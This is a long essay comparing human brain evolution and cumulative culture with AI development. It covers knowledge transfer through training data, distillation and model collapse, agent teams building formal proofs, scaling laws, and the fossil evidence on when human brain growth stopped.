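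### Was the model built to fit?

The cultural brain model reproduces several known correlations, such as the one between brain size and group size in primates. This would be weak support if the model had been adjusted to match, but Muthukrishna and colleagues say they tried a wide range of plausible values instead of choosing ones to fit the data. Still, the correlations were already known when they chose their assumptions, and the match is only rough. Among the simulated social learners, the correlation between brain size and group size is 0.72, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 in real primates. The correlation between brain size and the juvenile period is 0.17, compared with 0.61 in real primates. The simulation also represents the juvenile period only as a second round of learning, which the researchers say is closer to adolescence.

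Predictions about other animals are a better test. The model implies that brain size and group size should be closely linked only in species that rely on social learning, which might explain why the link is stronger in primates than in carnivores. According to Basava and colleagues, later data on whales and dolphins also agreed with the model, as did their preregistered test on cephalopods. But they acknowledge that other theories could predict the same pattern in cephalopods.

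Those tests concern the general idea that the benefits of knowledge can offset the energy a large brain uses, and the cephalopod test involved only animals that learn alone. The conditions for take-off are much harder to check because humans and their extinct relatives are the only known case. Fossils and stone tools might eventually show whether accurate copying came before the fastest brain growth, as the model requires, but teaching and conversation leave few direct traces.

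## Do AI systems already have what culture gave humans?

According to the cultural account, humans pulled ahead of other apes because each generation inherited most of what earlier generations had learned, added something, and passed it on with little loss. An AI system might do one of these things well and another badly, so the transfer test has to be applied to each one separately.

### An inheritance in text

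In Muthukrishna and colleagues' simulation, copying spread only after lone learners had built up some knowledge worth copying. Language models skip this stage because developers train them on what people have already written. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A person reading eight hours a day would need roughly 250,000 years to read that much text.

Training loses most of the detail in the text. Patel calculated that the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights (adjustable values) stores only about 0.07 bits per token of training text. Text in the model's context, the passage it is currently working on, takes up about 35 million times as much memory per token. Storage is a poor measure of what a model can use, but Karpathy described a similar difference in practice, calling what remains from training a "hazy recollection". He said that models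 give roughly correct answers about a book that was in their training data, and much better ones if the user pastes in the relevant chapter.

Training preserves common knowledge better than rare knowledge, and it can't pass on what nobody wrote down, such as how a potter judges wet clay by touch. Even so, the written record largely solves the start-up problem. Karpathy's early web-browsing system failed because it started without this knowledge.

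### Copying and distillation

Copying a model's weights passes on everything it has learned. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) describes an ideal chain of learners, in which each sees a little evidence and passes its complete updated beliefs to the next. The last learner then does as well as a single learner who saw all the evidence. Developers come close to this when they resume training from saved weights.

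An exact copy of an AI model contains nothing new. If two copies then learn different things, developers have no reliable way to combine their weights into one model that has learned both. Weights also work only in the model design they came from, so a developer who changes the design usually has to train the new model on text again or teach it from the old model's output.

Teaching one model from another's output is called distillation. The older model, or teacher, answers many prompts, and training adjusts the student to make the same answers more likely. If the developer can see the teacher's probabilities as well as its words, training can minimise

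loss = −Σ p(w) × log q(w)

where p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each possible next word w. The loss is smallest when q equals p, so a perfect student reproduces the teacher's mistakes along with its knowledge. It also learns only what the prompts bring out. A teacher that can read Welsh will pass on very little Welsh through a million answers about algebra.

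In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope compares human culture to distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs, because older people provide better "training data" for the young. One round of distillation can preserve much of the original model's ability, as when DeepSeek trained a mid-sized model on its largest model's answers.

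Repeated rounds of training on AI-written data are riskier. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the decline of models when developers train each new generation on more and more AI-written data. It typically appears within a few generations if each round includes too little fresh human data, and it is almost impossible to reverse.

Collapse can happen even if every model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly. Suppose a fact appears in one document of a large training set, and a model trained on that set writes a new one of the same size for the next model. The fact will appear once on average, but there is a 37 percent chance that it won't appear at all, and then no later model can learn it. After ten generations, the chance that it has vanished is 84 percent. For a fact that started in ten documents, the chance is 18 percent.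 Rare knowledge tends to disappear first, and the errors of real models worsen the loss.

Keeping the original data helps, because a fact that stays in the training set cannot be lost. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves for a simple statistical model that collapse is inevitable when synthetic data fully replaces real data, but that even 1 percent real data changes that result. However, *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persisted when real and synthetic data were mixed.

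Checking synthetic data also helps. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites work in which synthetic data restored the usual benefits of scale when it could be verified, though it also cites doubts about whether self-improvement lasts. Developers have no reason to discard the human text they already have, so AI-written text completely replaces it mostly in laboratory experiments. Filtering the AI-written text that keeps arriving is the more practical problem.

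### Do language models have a culture of their own?

In October 2025 Karpathy told Patel that AI systems did not have what culture gave humans. He imagined that an AI culture might begin as a giant scratchpad that a model edits as it works, or as a book that one model writes for others, and he saw no equivalent of either. He compared the models to "savant kids", with perfect memories but little real grasp of what they were doing.

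An experiment from the same year, Zhuang's *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025), resembles his scratchpad. Four small models solved mathematics problems separately. A solution could enter their shared memory only if all the other models judged it correct, and the clearest solutions had priority. Zhuang then trained every model on the shared memory and repeated the cycle. Average scores on four tests rose by 8.8 to 18.9 points, and were 2.9 to 6.5 points higher than with the best method of learning alone.

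Without the peer checks, the group's average fell from 54.8 to 37.8, below the 41.5 the same models averaged before the experiment. Sharing unchecked work was evidently worse than sharing nothing. However, the models were small, and answers in mathematics are easy to check.

Developers have also let AI agents write skills for later use. An agent is a language model that can run programs and carry out a long task without asking a person at each step. A skill is a written procedure, often with some code, that an agent can load when needed. In *SkillsBench* (2026), one agent wrote skills for a task and a fresh agent tried to use them. On all three combinations of model and software tested, the fresh agent scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than it did with no skills. Skills selected by people raised scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. *SoK* (2026), a survey, reports an average loss of only 1.3 points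 from agent-written skills on the same benchmark.

*MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports slightly better results for a system that also evaluates and manages the skills it writes. The system did better with these skills than with none, though human-written ones helped more. A large library adds another difficulty, because an agent has to notice which skill it needs. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude loaded skills 62 percent of the time when the right ones were directly available, and 44 percent of the time when it had to search a collection of about 34,000. The simulated animals in the cultural brain model had a similar problem finding knowledgeable others to copy.

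*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can invent something and pass it on. Two agents had to treat a sick alien. One could see the symptoms, the other had the list of treatments, and every character they sent used up a second of their time. When time was short and they could talk freely between rounds, pairs of strong models invented compact codes. One pair shortened a long instruction about playing a gentle tone near all six of the alien's faces to "@L12gA".

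After 14 rounds, a newcomer replaced one of the agents and had to learn the code by watching it used for up to ten rounds. With one code, the success rate rose from 85 percent for the original pair to 97 percent for the new pair. With another, it fell from 94 to 55 percent. Llama 3.3, a weaker model, never invented a code but could partly learn one from a stronger model.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that current models have the ingredients for cumulative culture. That seems fair, but each newcomer learned from an agent that had helped invent the code, so the experiment covers only one handover. Accumulation would require a long chain of newcomers whose codes kept improving.

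### What large teams have built

Mathematical proof is a good setting for agents to accumulate knowledge, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic, the team proved about 29,500 smaller theorems along the way.

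Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of which statements depend on which and describes each statement in ordinary language, so agents can find and reuse a result instead of proving it again. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone worked on its proof, and they caught several false ones.

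*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run without Prove2Me. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, which claimed tasks and shared notes in an ordinary database. The team used a third as many tokens as the first run, although it had a newer model and some results from the earlier proof.

The company Axiom Math took on a larger proof, the roughly 15,000-page classification of finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed the agents. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors.

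| | Fermat, first run | Fermat, second run | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 | dozens |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | about 2 million | 43.1 million |
| Human direction during the work | occasional priorities and encouragement | none, apart from 19 automatic reminders | direction by company staff |
| Starting material | a published proof, Lean's main library and 106 files adapted from human projects | 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence outline and 47 proved results | the published papers and a blueprint |

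People supplied the goal and the main approach in all three projects. In the first Fermat run, the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line goal, but the agents followed a simplified version of the proof Andrew Wiles published in 1995. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a grant to formalise the same theorem, said that we learn nothing about mathematics itself from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

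The agents built thousands of results on top of each other's work, largely by themselves. That is much more accumulation than Karpathy had seen a year earlier. The results can also outlast the team that produced them. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a 16-million-line library of geometry that researchers and AI agents can use in new proofs. The library is close to Karpathy's idea of a book that models write for other models.

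Agents cooperate less well without a common goal. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, but struggle when they deal with long-lived peers with their own goals. In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues simulated everyday tasks such as ordering food for a group. In all four of their environments, the group did worse when each person had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Human culture grew among people who mostly pursued their own goals, so the proof teams are only a partial counterpart to it.

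### Can a model surpass the people it learned from?

A model trained to predict human text isn't rewarded for being wiser than the people who wrote it. If the writers believed a false theory, the best prediction repeats it. Some people conclude that such a model can approach human ability but never exceed it.

This argument does not account for how many people wrote the text. Suppose five experts independently answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 70 percent chance of being right. The majority will be right 84 percent of the time, so a model that learned to give the majority's answer would be right more often than any of the experts. The model would have no such advantage if the experts all made the same mistakes.

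A model can also combine knowledge that no single person has. Axiom's project exposed a gap in a proof from 1986. *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, reports that the repair rested on a theory the mathematician Ronald Solomon developed in 1976. The materials for the repair had therefore been available for decades. Solomon and another expert, Richard Lyons, took part in the repair, so it was not the work of AI alone.

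Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. An author can multiply two large primes and print the product followed by the factors. To predict the factors, a model would have to factor the product, which is far harder than multiplying. Some training goals are therefore beyond the authors' own ability, although that doesn't mean a model will reach them.

Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, gets around the ceiling more directly. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what succeeded, so no human solution is needed. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, 5,000 attempts will yield about five correct solutions to learn from, and the model may then be able to solve problems that were slightly too hard before. AlphaZero surpassed human players without studying their games, and Anthropic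 has reported a new result by Claude about the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed.

The ceiling may still matter where this method works badly. A model that succeeds once in a billion attempts has almost nothing to learn from. If human judges mark the answers, training favours whatever they approve of, so their judgement becomes the limit. And an untested drug still needs a trial, however much a model reasons about old papers.

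Karpathy raised a different worry with Patel, that agents did poorly in situations unlike anything on the internet, perhaps because they relied too much on remembered knowledge. He wanted researchers to remove some of that knowledge and keep what he called the "cognitive core", the general methods of solving problems. If he is right, the inherited knowledge that models start with also holds them back a little.

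### More compute or better accumulation?

The simple formula for a culture's stock of skills, S = I / (1 − f), suggests two ways to get more from AI. More compute raises I, the number of discoveries in each generation, and better records and teaching raise f, the fraction of skills that survives to the next. If f is 90 percent, doubling compute doubles the eventual stock. Raising f to 95 percent has the same effect, and doing so with a shared database may cost far less than building a second data centre.

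A library of checked proofs brings f close to 1, so the stock can keep growing for as long as agents add to it. The compute used to prove a result then benefits every later project that uses the proof. If agents share nothing, a thousand of them may each use compute to prove the same result.

Accumulation can also make up for some of the difference in model size. Zhuang's models had 1 to 4 billion weights, and working together brought them closer to the performance of models with more than 70 billion. But accumulation can't replace strong models altogether. In the alien experiment, only the stronger models invented codes, which suggests using a few expensive models to make discoveries and many cheap ones to apply them.

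Adding agents also has diminishing returns. If 5 percent of a project's work must be done in sequence, no number of agents can finish the project more than 20 times faster than one agent could. Practical limits may come sooner. When Martin's team ran 100 agents on a shared computer, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the computer ran out of capacity. The team later gave each agent a separate virtual machine.

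Even if larger models began to bring smaller gains, AI as a whole could keep improving for some time by making better use of what earlier models had found. The case for this is strongest in mathematics and programming, where agents can check a result before they add it to a shared memory. Where they can't check results, a larger shared memory may mostly spread mistakes.

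## Is a bigger brain like more compute?

Developers can enlarge an AI model without changing its design, so they can measure quite precisely how much the extra size improves performance. No comparison between animal brains isolates the effect of size as cleanly. Primates come closest, because their brains range from a few grams to about 1.5 kilograms and seem to share one basic design.

### How many neurons a gram buys

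A heavier brain doesn't always have many more neurons. In rodents the neurons themselves get larger as the brain grows, while in primates they stay about the same size. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, expressed the difference as two power laws, where M is brain mass and N is the number of neurons:

rodents: M ∝ N^1.55

primates: M ∝ N^1.06

A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times as heavy, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only about 11 times as heavy. Doubling brain mass increases the number of neurons by 56 percent in rodents and 93 percent in primates. A capybara's 75-gram brain has 1.6 billion neurons, while a capuchin monkey's 52-gram brain has 3.7 billion.

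Primates appear to be the exception. According to *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, hoofed mammals such as pigs and antelopes have about as many neurons for their brain mass as rodents do. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* argues that rules shared by such distantly related groups probably applied to the early placental mammals too.

Herculano-Houzel used both rules to predict what a brain of human size should contain.

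| Brain of about 1.5 kg | All neurons | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the rodent rule | 12 billion | 2 billion |
| Predicted by the primate rule | 93 billion | 25 billion |
| Actual human | 86 billion | 16 billion |

The total number of neurons in the human brain is close to the primate prediction, which is why she calls it a scaled-up primate brain. The match is weaker in the cortex, which has about a third fewer neurons than predicted. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* also accepts the scaled-up view but notes that the brain's parts did not all grow in proportion. It attributes the human brain's size mainly to fast fetal growth that continues into early infancy, which required changes in the activity of only a few regulatory genes.

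The wiring also changes with size. *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) reports that as the primate cortex gains neurons, a smaller share of them connect to distant regions. Based on the exponents it gives, in a cortex with ten times as many neurons, that share is about 30 percent smaller and the long-distance fibres are about 75 percent longer on average. A larger primate brain therefore does more of its work locally. Shulman says in his chat with Yudkowsky that signals take longer to cross a large brain with thinly spread neurons, so an elephant or whale may think more slowly than a primate with as many neurons.

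Herculano-Houzel used the rules to make predictions about elephant brains before anyone had counted their neurons. The rodent rule predicted 3 billion neurons in the elephant's cortex and the primate rule predicted 62 billion. The later count of 5.6 billion was much closer to the rodent figure. But neither rule predicted the elephant's enormous cerebellum.

Whales may be a more serious problem for the idea that humans are the most intelligent animals because they have the most cortical neurons. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion cortical neurons, more than twice the human figure. Other estimates for whales are far lower. If the high estimate is right, either intelligence depends on something besides neuron count, or pilot whales are more intelligent than we are and we haven't noticed.

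### Do animals with bigger brains do better on tests?

The main evidence that bigger brains act like more compute is Evan MacLean's comparison of 36 species, in which absolute brain volume predicted self-control best. *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes a task that MacLean's team used besides the transparent cylinder. An animal repeatedly found food in one place, then watched it being moved to another and had to resist searching the old place.

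It is doubtful whether such tasks measure intelligence, or even self-control. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* distinguishes holding back a movement from the more demanding task of giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. In *Self-control has a social role in primates*, Dunbar and Shultz (2025) analysed five tasks that other researchers had described as tests of inhibition. The scores fell into two groups, which suggests that the tasks measure at least two abilities. Dunbar and Shultz also cite evidence that inhibition correlates with brain size in primates but perhaps not in other mammals or in birds.

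Larger-brained birds do better on the cylinder task than smaller-brained ones, according to *Bird brains* (Chappell, 2016), but birds as a group do as well as primates with much larger brains. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* attributes crows' success to their densely packed neurons. Neuron density may not be the whole explanation, because *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports strong performance from a songbird with a far smaller brain than a crow's.

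Tests of problem solving show a similar pattern. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a review, describes a study in which 39 species of carnivore tried to open a puzzle box. Species with larger brains for their body size succeeded more often. In *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild*, songbird species with larger brains solved more problems, and this held for both absolute and relative brain size. Even so, the review calls the link between brain size and ability "highly controversial".

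These results make most sense if brain size matters mainly among animals with similar brains. Likewise, the number of parameters (adjustable values) in an AI model is a fair guide to its ability when comparing models from the same family, but a poor guide when the models differ in design or training.

It is much harder to say how fast ability grows. Herculano-Houzel notes that humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, which have about three times as many as baboons. She suspects that the step from gorilla to human adds more ability than the step from baboon to gorilla, because neurons work in combination and some abilities may need a minimum number. No test has measured this. The percentage of trials an animal gets right can't exceed 100, so it would hide any such acceleration.

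### Brain size among people

People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests. In 2022, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people, and most reasonable analyses gave a correlation in the mid-0.20s. A correlation of 0.25 means brain volume accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in scores (0.25² = 0.0625). In his chat with Yudkowsky, Shulman put the correlation at 0.3 to 0.4 after correcting for errors in the tests.

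Part of the correlation could come from childhood nutrition or disease, which can affect both brain growth and test scores. Comparing siblings removes many such differences between families. Herculano-Houzel cites a small early study that found no significant link within families. But in 2019 James Lee and colleagues compared siblings in a sample of about 1,000 people and found a correlation of 0.18. So larger brains probably raise scores, though by less than the overall correlation suggests.

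Shulman used such figures in his interview with Patel, who had asked why evolution did not make everyone as intelligent as the cleverest people. The standard deviation of brain size is about 10 percent, so Shulman treated a doubling as a rise of eight standard deviations. (Adding 10 percent at a time takes ten steps to double, and compounding takes about seven.) With a correlation of 0.25, the gain in ability is

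8 × 0.25 = 2 standard deviations

or 30 IQ points, enough to take an average person into the top 2 or 3 percent. The brain's energy use would rise from 20 percent of the body's present budget to 40 percent.

This estimate goes far beyond the data. If brain size follows a bell curve, fewer than one person in a quadrillion is eight standard deviations above average. Herculano-Houzel warns against assuming that differences between individuals work like differences between species. In her preliminary data, rats with larger brains did not have more neurons. A person whose brain doubled in both size and neuron count might gain much more than 30 points, or less if the wiring did not adapt.

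The estimate also assumes the whole correlation is causal. The gain falls to about 22 points with the sibling figure of 0.18 and rises to 48 with Shulman's highest corrected figure of 0.4.

The weakest part of Shulman's argument is his use of income to judge whether the extra ability would have been worth the energy. He said that greater ability raises income by only one or two percent on average, even in a modern economy, but he did not say how much more ability he meant. If he meant one IQ point, the usual unit for estimates of this size, then 30 points would compound to between 35 and 81 percent more income, which would be a good return on 20 percent more energy.

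Income is a poor stand-in for fitness. Modern employers pay for engineering and medicine, which foragers did not practise, and people with higher incomes do not reliably have more children. Shulman has a better argument, which does not depend on wages. If solving a mathematical puzzle could have defeated malaria, he argues, selection would have raised mathematical ability quickly, and he sees no sign of such strong selection. So a larger brain could have improved cognition substantially while improving fitness only a little.

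### What growing brains imply about returns

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, was more optimistic about the returns to intelligence while our ancestors' brains were growing over millions of years. He started from the equilibrium condition that the last unit of energy adds as much fitness in the brain as in the immune system. Suppose a mutation improves the brain's algorithms, so it can do the same work with 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. If extra thinking adds little fitness, the saved energy is better used elsewhere in the body, and the brain should shrink.

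But brains grew over human evolution. Yudkowsky inferred that better algorithms had made extra brain tissue more valuable, and that neither the cognitive nor the fitness return had fallen steeply. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox. When lamps become more efficient, people may use so much more light that they spend more on it.

A simple formula shows how steep the fall in returns would have to be. Suppose

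fitness = k × ln(q × b) − p × b

where b is brain size, q is the amount of useful thinking each gram does, k is the value of thinking to the animal, and p is the fitness lost by feeding each gram. The logarithm means that each doubling of thought adds the same benefit. Fitness is highest when k/b = p, so the best brain size is

b = k / p

The efficiency of the algorithms, q, cancels out, so with logarithmic returns, better algorithms make the animal cleverer but leave its brain the same size. Better algorithms shrink the brain if returns diminish faster than this, and enlarge it if they diminish more slowly.

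The growth of our ancestors' brains would therefore be evidence of better than logarithmic returns if nothing but their algorithms had changed, but k and p probably changed too. Cooking and richer food made a large brain easier to feed, which lowered p, while tools, culture and clever rivals made thinking more valuable, which raised k. If k/p tripled, brain size would triple even with logarithmic returns and no improvement in algorithms.

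Yudkowsky accepts that selection probably shifted towards intelligence, since competition between humans depends more on brains than competition between scorpions does, but he argues that every improvement still had to be useful enough to spread. A mutation with a fitness advantage of s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a population of N individuals, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. In a population of half a million, a mutation with a 3 percent advantage has about a 6 percent chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations. If the advantage is a hundred times smaller, spreading takes about 87,500 generations, or more than two million years. Our ancestors could not have accumulated many such small improvements one after another.

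But this reply sets a minimum only for the fitness return. If females prefer the cleverest male, or a slightly better schemer wins most of the contests in a group, a tiny gain in ability can bring many more offspring. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a machine working on a problem in biology would get no such outsized reward for being slightly better. He still thinks only a "baroque interpretation" of the fossil record could hide diminishing returns in this way. That seems too confident, given how much social rivalry may have mattered in human evolution.

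He also argues that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees must lie in algorithms, because evolution could have enlarged the brain quickly if size had been enough. The guppies bred for larger brains support his claim that brain size can evolve quickly. But our ancestors' brains may have grown slowly because they had to wait for better food or for more knowledge worth learning.

The safest conclusion from his argument is that large gains in ability do not always need exponentially more hardware. Our ancestors became human with only a three- or fourfold increase in brain tissue. AI developers have so far relied on much larger increases in hardware. OpenAI used roughly 5,000 times as much compute to train GPT-4 as to train GPT-2.

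### What ten times more buys an AI model

In 2020 OpenAI researchers published scaling laws suggesting that developers should spend most extra compute on larger models and only a little on more training text. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and came to a different conclusion. Their formula was

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where L is the model's error in predicting the next token, N is its number of parameters, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. They reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

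"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" recommends increasing parameters and data in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens for each parameter. To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, an earlier model that was four times as large and had used about the same compute.

In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed much of the data from a graph in the paper and found that the published formula fitted it badly. The fitting software had stopped too early. Their corrected values were E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The two versions give these errors for Chinchilla and for larger versions of it:

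| Model | Error, 2022 values | Error, 2024 values |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times the parameters | 1.89 | 1.93 |
| Ten times the data | 1.86 | 1.93 |
| Ten times both | 1.81 | 1.89 |

With either set of values, using ten times as many parameters reduces the error by only about 2 percent. The correction mainly changes the estimated benefit of more data, which is now about equal to the benefit of more parameters. Increasing both tenfold takes about 100 times the compute and removes roughly half of the error above E. These values describe one model design and one collection of text, so they cannot predict the error of a 2026 model, but most later language models show the same pattern of steadily diminishing returns.

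### Are animals under-trained?

Shulman applied the Chinchilla rule of 20 training tokens per parameter to brains and concluded that a human-sized brain should ideally have many millions of years of education. The human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. If each connection counts as a parameter, the brain needs 2,000 trillion tokens, which would take 63 million years at one token a second.

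The result depends almost entirely on what counts as a lesson. Each eye sends the brain roughly 10 million bits a second, while a token carries at most about 17 bits. If we count raw bits, a person takes in the required amount in about 50 years. But most of what the eyes send repeats what they sent a moment earlier, so the right figure is probably somewhere in between. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter also comes from networks that learn from text, and Shulman himself thinks brains learn more efficiently than those networks.

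His qualitative point is more convincing. AI developers now often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because small models cost less to run. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on more than 200 tokens per parameter. An animal has to feed its brain for life, so it has a similar reason to have a smaller brain and train it for longer. The risk of dying young prevents this, so animals probably get less training than would suit the size of their brains.

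### Are these returns good or bad?

In early 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that scaling up AI brings extremely poor returns. In OpenAI's 2020 results, halving the error took about a million times as much compute. The compute needed therefore grows as the 20th power of accuracy, if accuracy is defined as one divided by the error. The pattern was similar for OpenAI's o1 model, which reasons at length before answering. Each equal gain in its score on a mathematics contest took several times as much compute as the one before. Ord compared this to searching for an answer by brute force.

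But customers pay for finished tasks, and a small drop in error can make many more tasks possible. *Scaling laws vs individual differences*, a blog post about a different puzzle, suggests that as error falls, the number of solvable tasks may grow fast enough to cancel out the diminishing returns.

Long tasks show how this could happen. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An AI system that makes a mistake on 0.5 percent of steps finishes the job 0.7 percent of the time. If its error rate halves repeatedly, its success rate rises to 8 percent, then 29, 54 and 73. Even if each halving takes 100 times as much compute, the first turns a system that almost always fails into one that occasionally succeeds, and the next two raise the success rate by even more. After that the gains shrink, because the system already finishes most of these jobs.

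Ord is therefore right about error, but that doesn't settle how much the improvements are worth. He acknowledges that financial returns could rise much faster than accuracy. Whether they do depends on how many valuable jobs are just beyond what current systems can do, and nobody has counted them. Biologists have the same problem with brains, because a small improvement in cognition can greatly increase an animal's fitness if it lets the animal open nuts that its rivals cannot.

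### Why people differ so much

The puzzle in *Scaling laws vs individual differences* is that people's brains are nearly the same size, yet their abilities differ enormously. By the 2022 formula, 10 percent more parameters would have reduced Chinchilla's error by only slightly more than 0.1 percent. But a few people make most of the major discoveries in mathematics, while others struggle with simple arithmetic.

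One possible explanation is again that a tiny fall in error makes many more tasks possible. The differences may also look larger than they are because intelligence tests leave out tasks that nearly everyone can do, such as recognising a face or following a conversation. Computers found these tasks very hard until recently.

Harmful mutations probably matter too. Everyone carries many slightly damaging ones, and selection removes them faster the more they reduce survival or reproduction. Shulman suggests that if resistance to malaria mattered more than a little extra intelligence, mutations that impair the brain would have lasted longer. Such mutations might make signals between neurons less reliable. According to the blog post, this would harm long chains of reasoning more than recognising an object at a glance.

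People may also differ in how their brains are connected, how quickly the connections change, or what they enjoy thinking about. In the comments on the post, a reader compares brains to training runs in which every setting varies slightly and some chips make multiplication errors. The effect of size would be hard to see between individuals but clearer between species, because averaging over many individuals removes much of the noise.

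The post's author favours a mixture of task difficulty and harmful mutations. Brain volume explains only about 6 percent of the variation in test scores, so brains of the same size must differ greatly in ability. Yudkowsky's example is the mathematician John von Neumann, who was far more productive than most scientists without having a brain twice the normal size. For AI, this suggests looking for gains from better algorithms and data as well as larger models.

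### Returns in 2026

Developers seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate the returns to compute from prices and test scores. Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project gives models an IQ test with questions intended to be absent from their training data. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude 5 Opus scored 130 and the smaller Claude 5 Sonnet scored 113, while Opus cost 2.5 times as much per token. If price is a fair guide to size, doubling a model's size adds about 13 points, compared with Shulman's estimate of 30 points for doubling the size of the human brain.

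This comparison is very rough. Prices include profit, the two models may differ in more than size, and IQ tests were not designed for systems that know a great deal but fail at some easy tasks. A comparison over a longer period gives a similar result. The best scores on the test rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by mid-2026, while compute and better algorithms together improved training roughly tenfold a year, so each tenfold improvement added about 15 points. The gap between Opus and Sonnet implies about 21 points for a tenfold increase in training compute, assuming that a model 2.5 times larger also trains on 2.5 times as much data and so takes about six times the compute.

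Inference compute, which a model uses while working on a task, brings large gains when a computer can check the answers. A model that solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. If its chance is one in a million, 100 attempts hardly help. How much inference compute a task needs depends on how good the model is and how well its copies work together. For example, the second team of Claude agents to prove Fermat's Last Theorem used a newer model and far fewer tokens than the first.

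Most better training algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result by a roughly constant factor, and Epoch has estimated that together they reduce it about threefold a year. A few also make each further increase in compute more valuable. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, and they attributed most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 to the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

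The closest match between brains and AI is between brain size and compute. The primate brain, like the transformer, gets more from each increase in size, and its advantage over the rodent brain grows with scale. The comparison therefore passes the first two checks of the transfer test for size within one design, and in AI experiments, larger models of the same design also do better. But it doesn't support converting brain measurements into compute forecasts, because our ancestors' food, childhoods and culture changed as their brains tripled in size, and nobody can tell how much of the gain in ability came from the extra neurons.

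## Why did human brains stop growing, and will AI level off too?

Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about two million years and then stopped growing. If they stopped because more brain tissue no longer made anyone cleverer, AI developers might run into a similar limit with larger models. But the halt has no bearing on AI if it happened because newborns' heads had to fit through the pelvis.

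### What the skulls show

*When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?* (DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues, 2021) uses 985 skull volumes from the past ten million years to estimate when the trend in brain size changed. The brains of *Australopithecus* stayed near 450 cubic centimetres (cc) from 3.5 to 2 million years ago. Growth sped up sharply about 2.1 million years ago, when early *Homo erectus* was alive, and slowed somewhat about 1.5 million years ago. At the faster rate, brain volume would multiply by 2.2 in a million years, and at the slower rate by about 1.5.

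The growth may have been less steady than that. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, found two periods of growth, from 2 to 1.5 million years ago and from 700,000 to 10,000 years ago, with 800,000 years of little change in between. If he is right, brain growth had already stopped and restarted once, so even a very long pause doesn't necessarily mean a lineage has reached its limit.

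Neanderthal brains were about as large as those of the *Homo sapiens* who lived at the same time. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives an average of 1,499 cc for 29 *Homo sapiens* from the later part of the last ice age. The Neanderthal average was 1,415 cc overall but 1,567 cc for ten late individuals, so which species had larger brains depends on which skulls one counts. The two lineages had differently shaped skulls but brains of similar size, which suggests that similar limits applied to both. This evidence is weak, though, because both inherited fairly large brains from a common ancestor.

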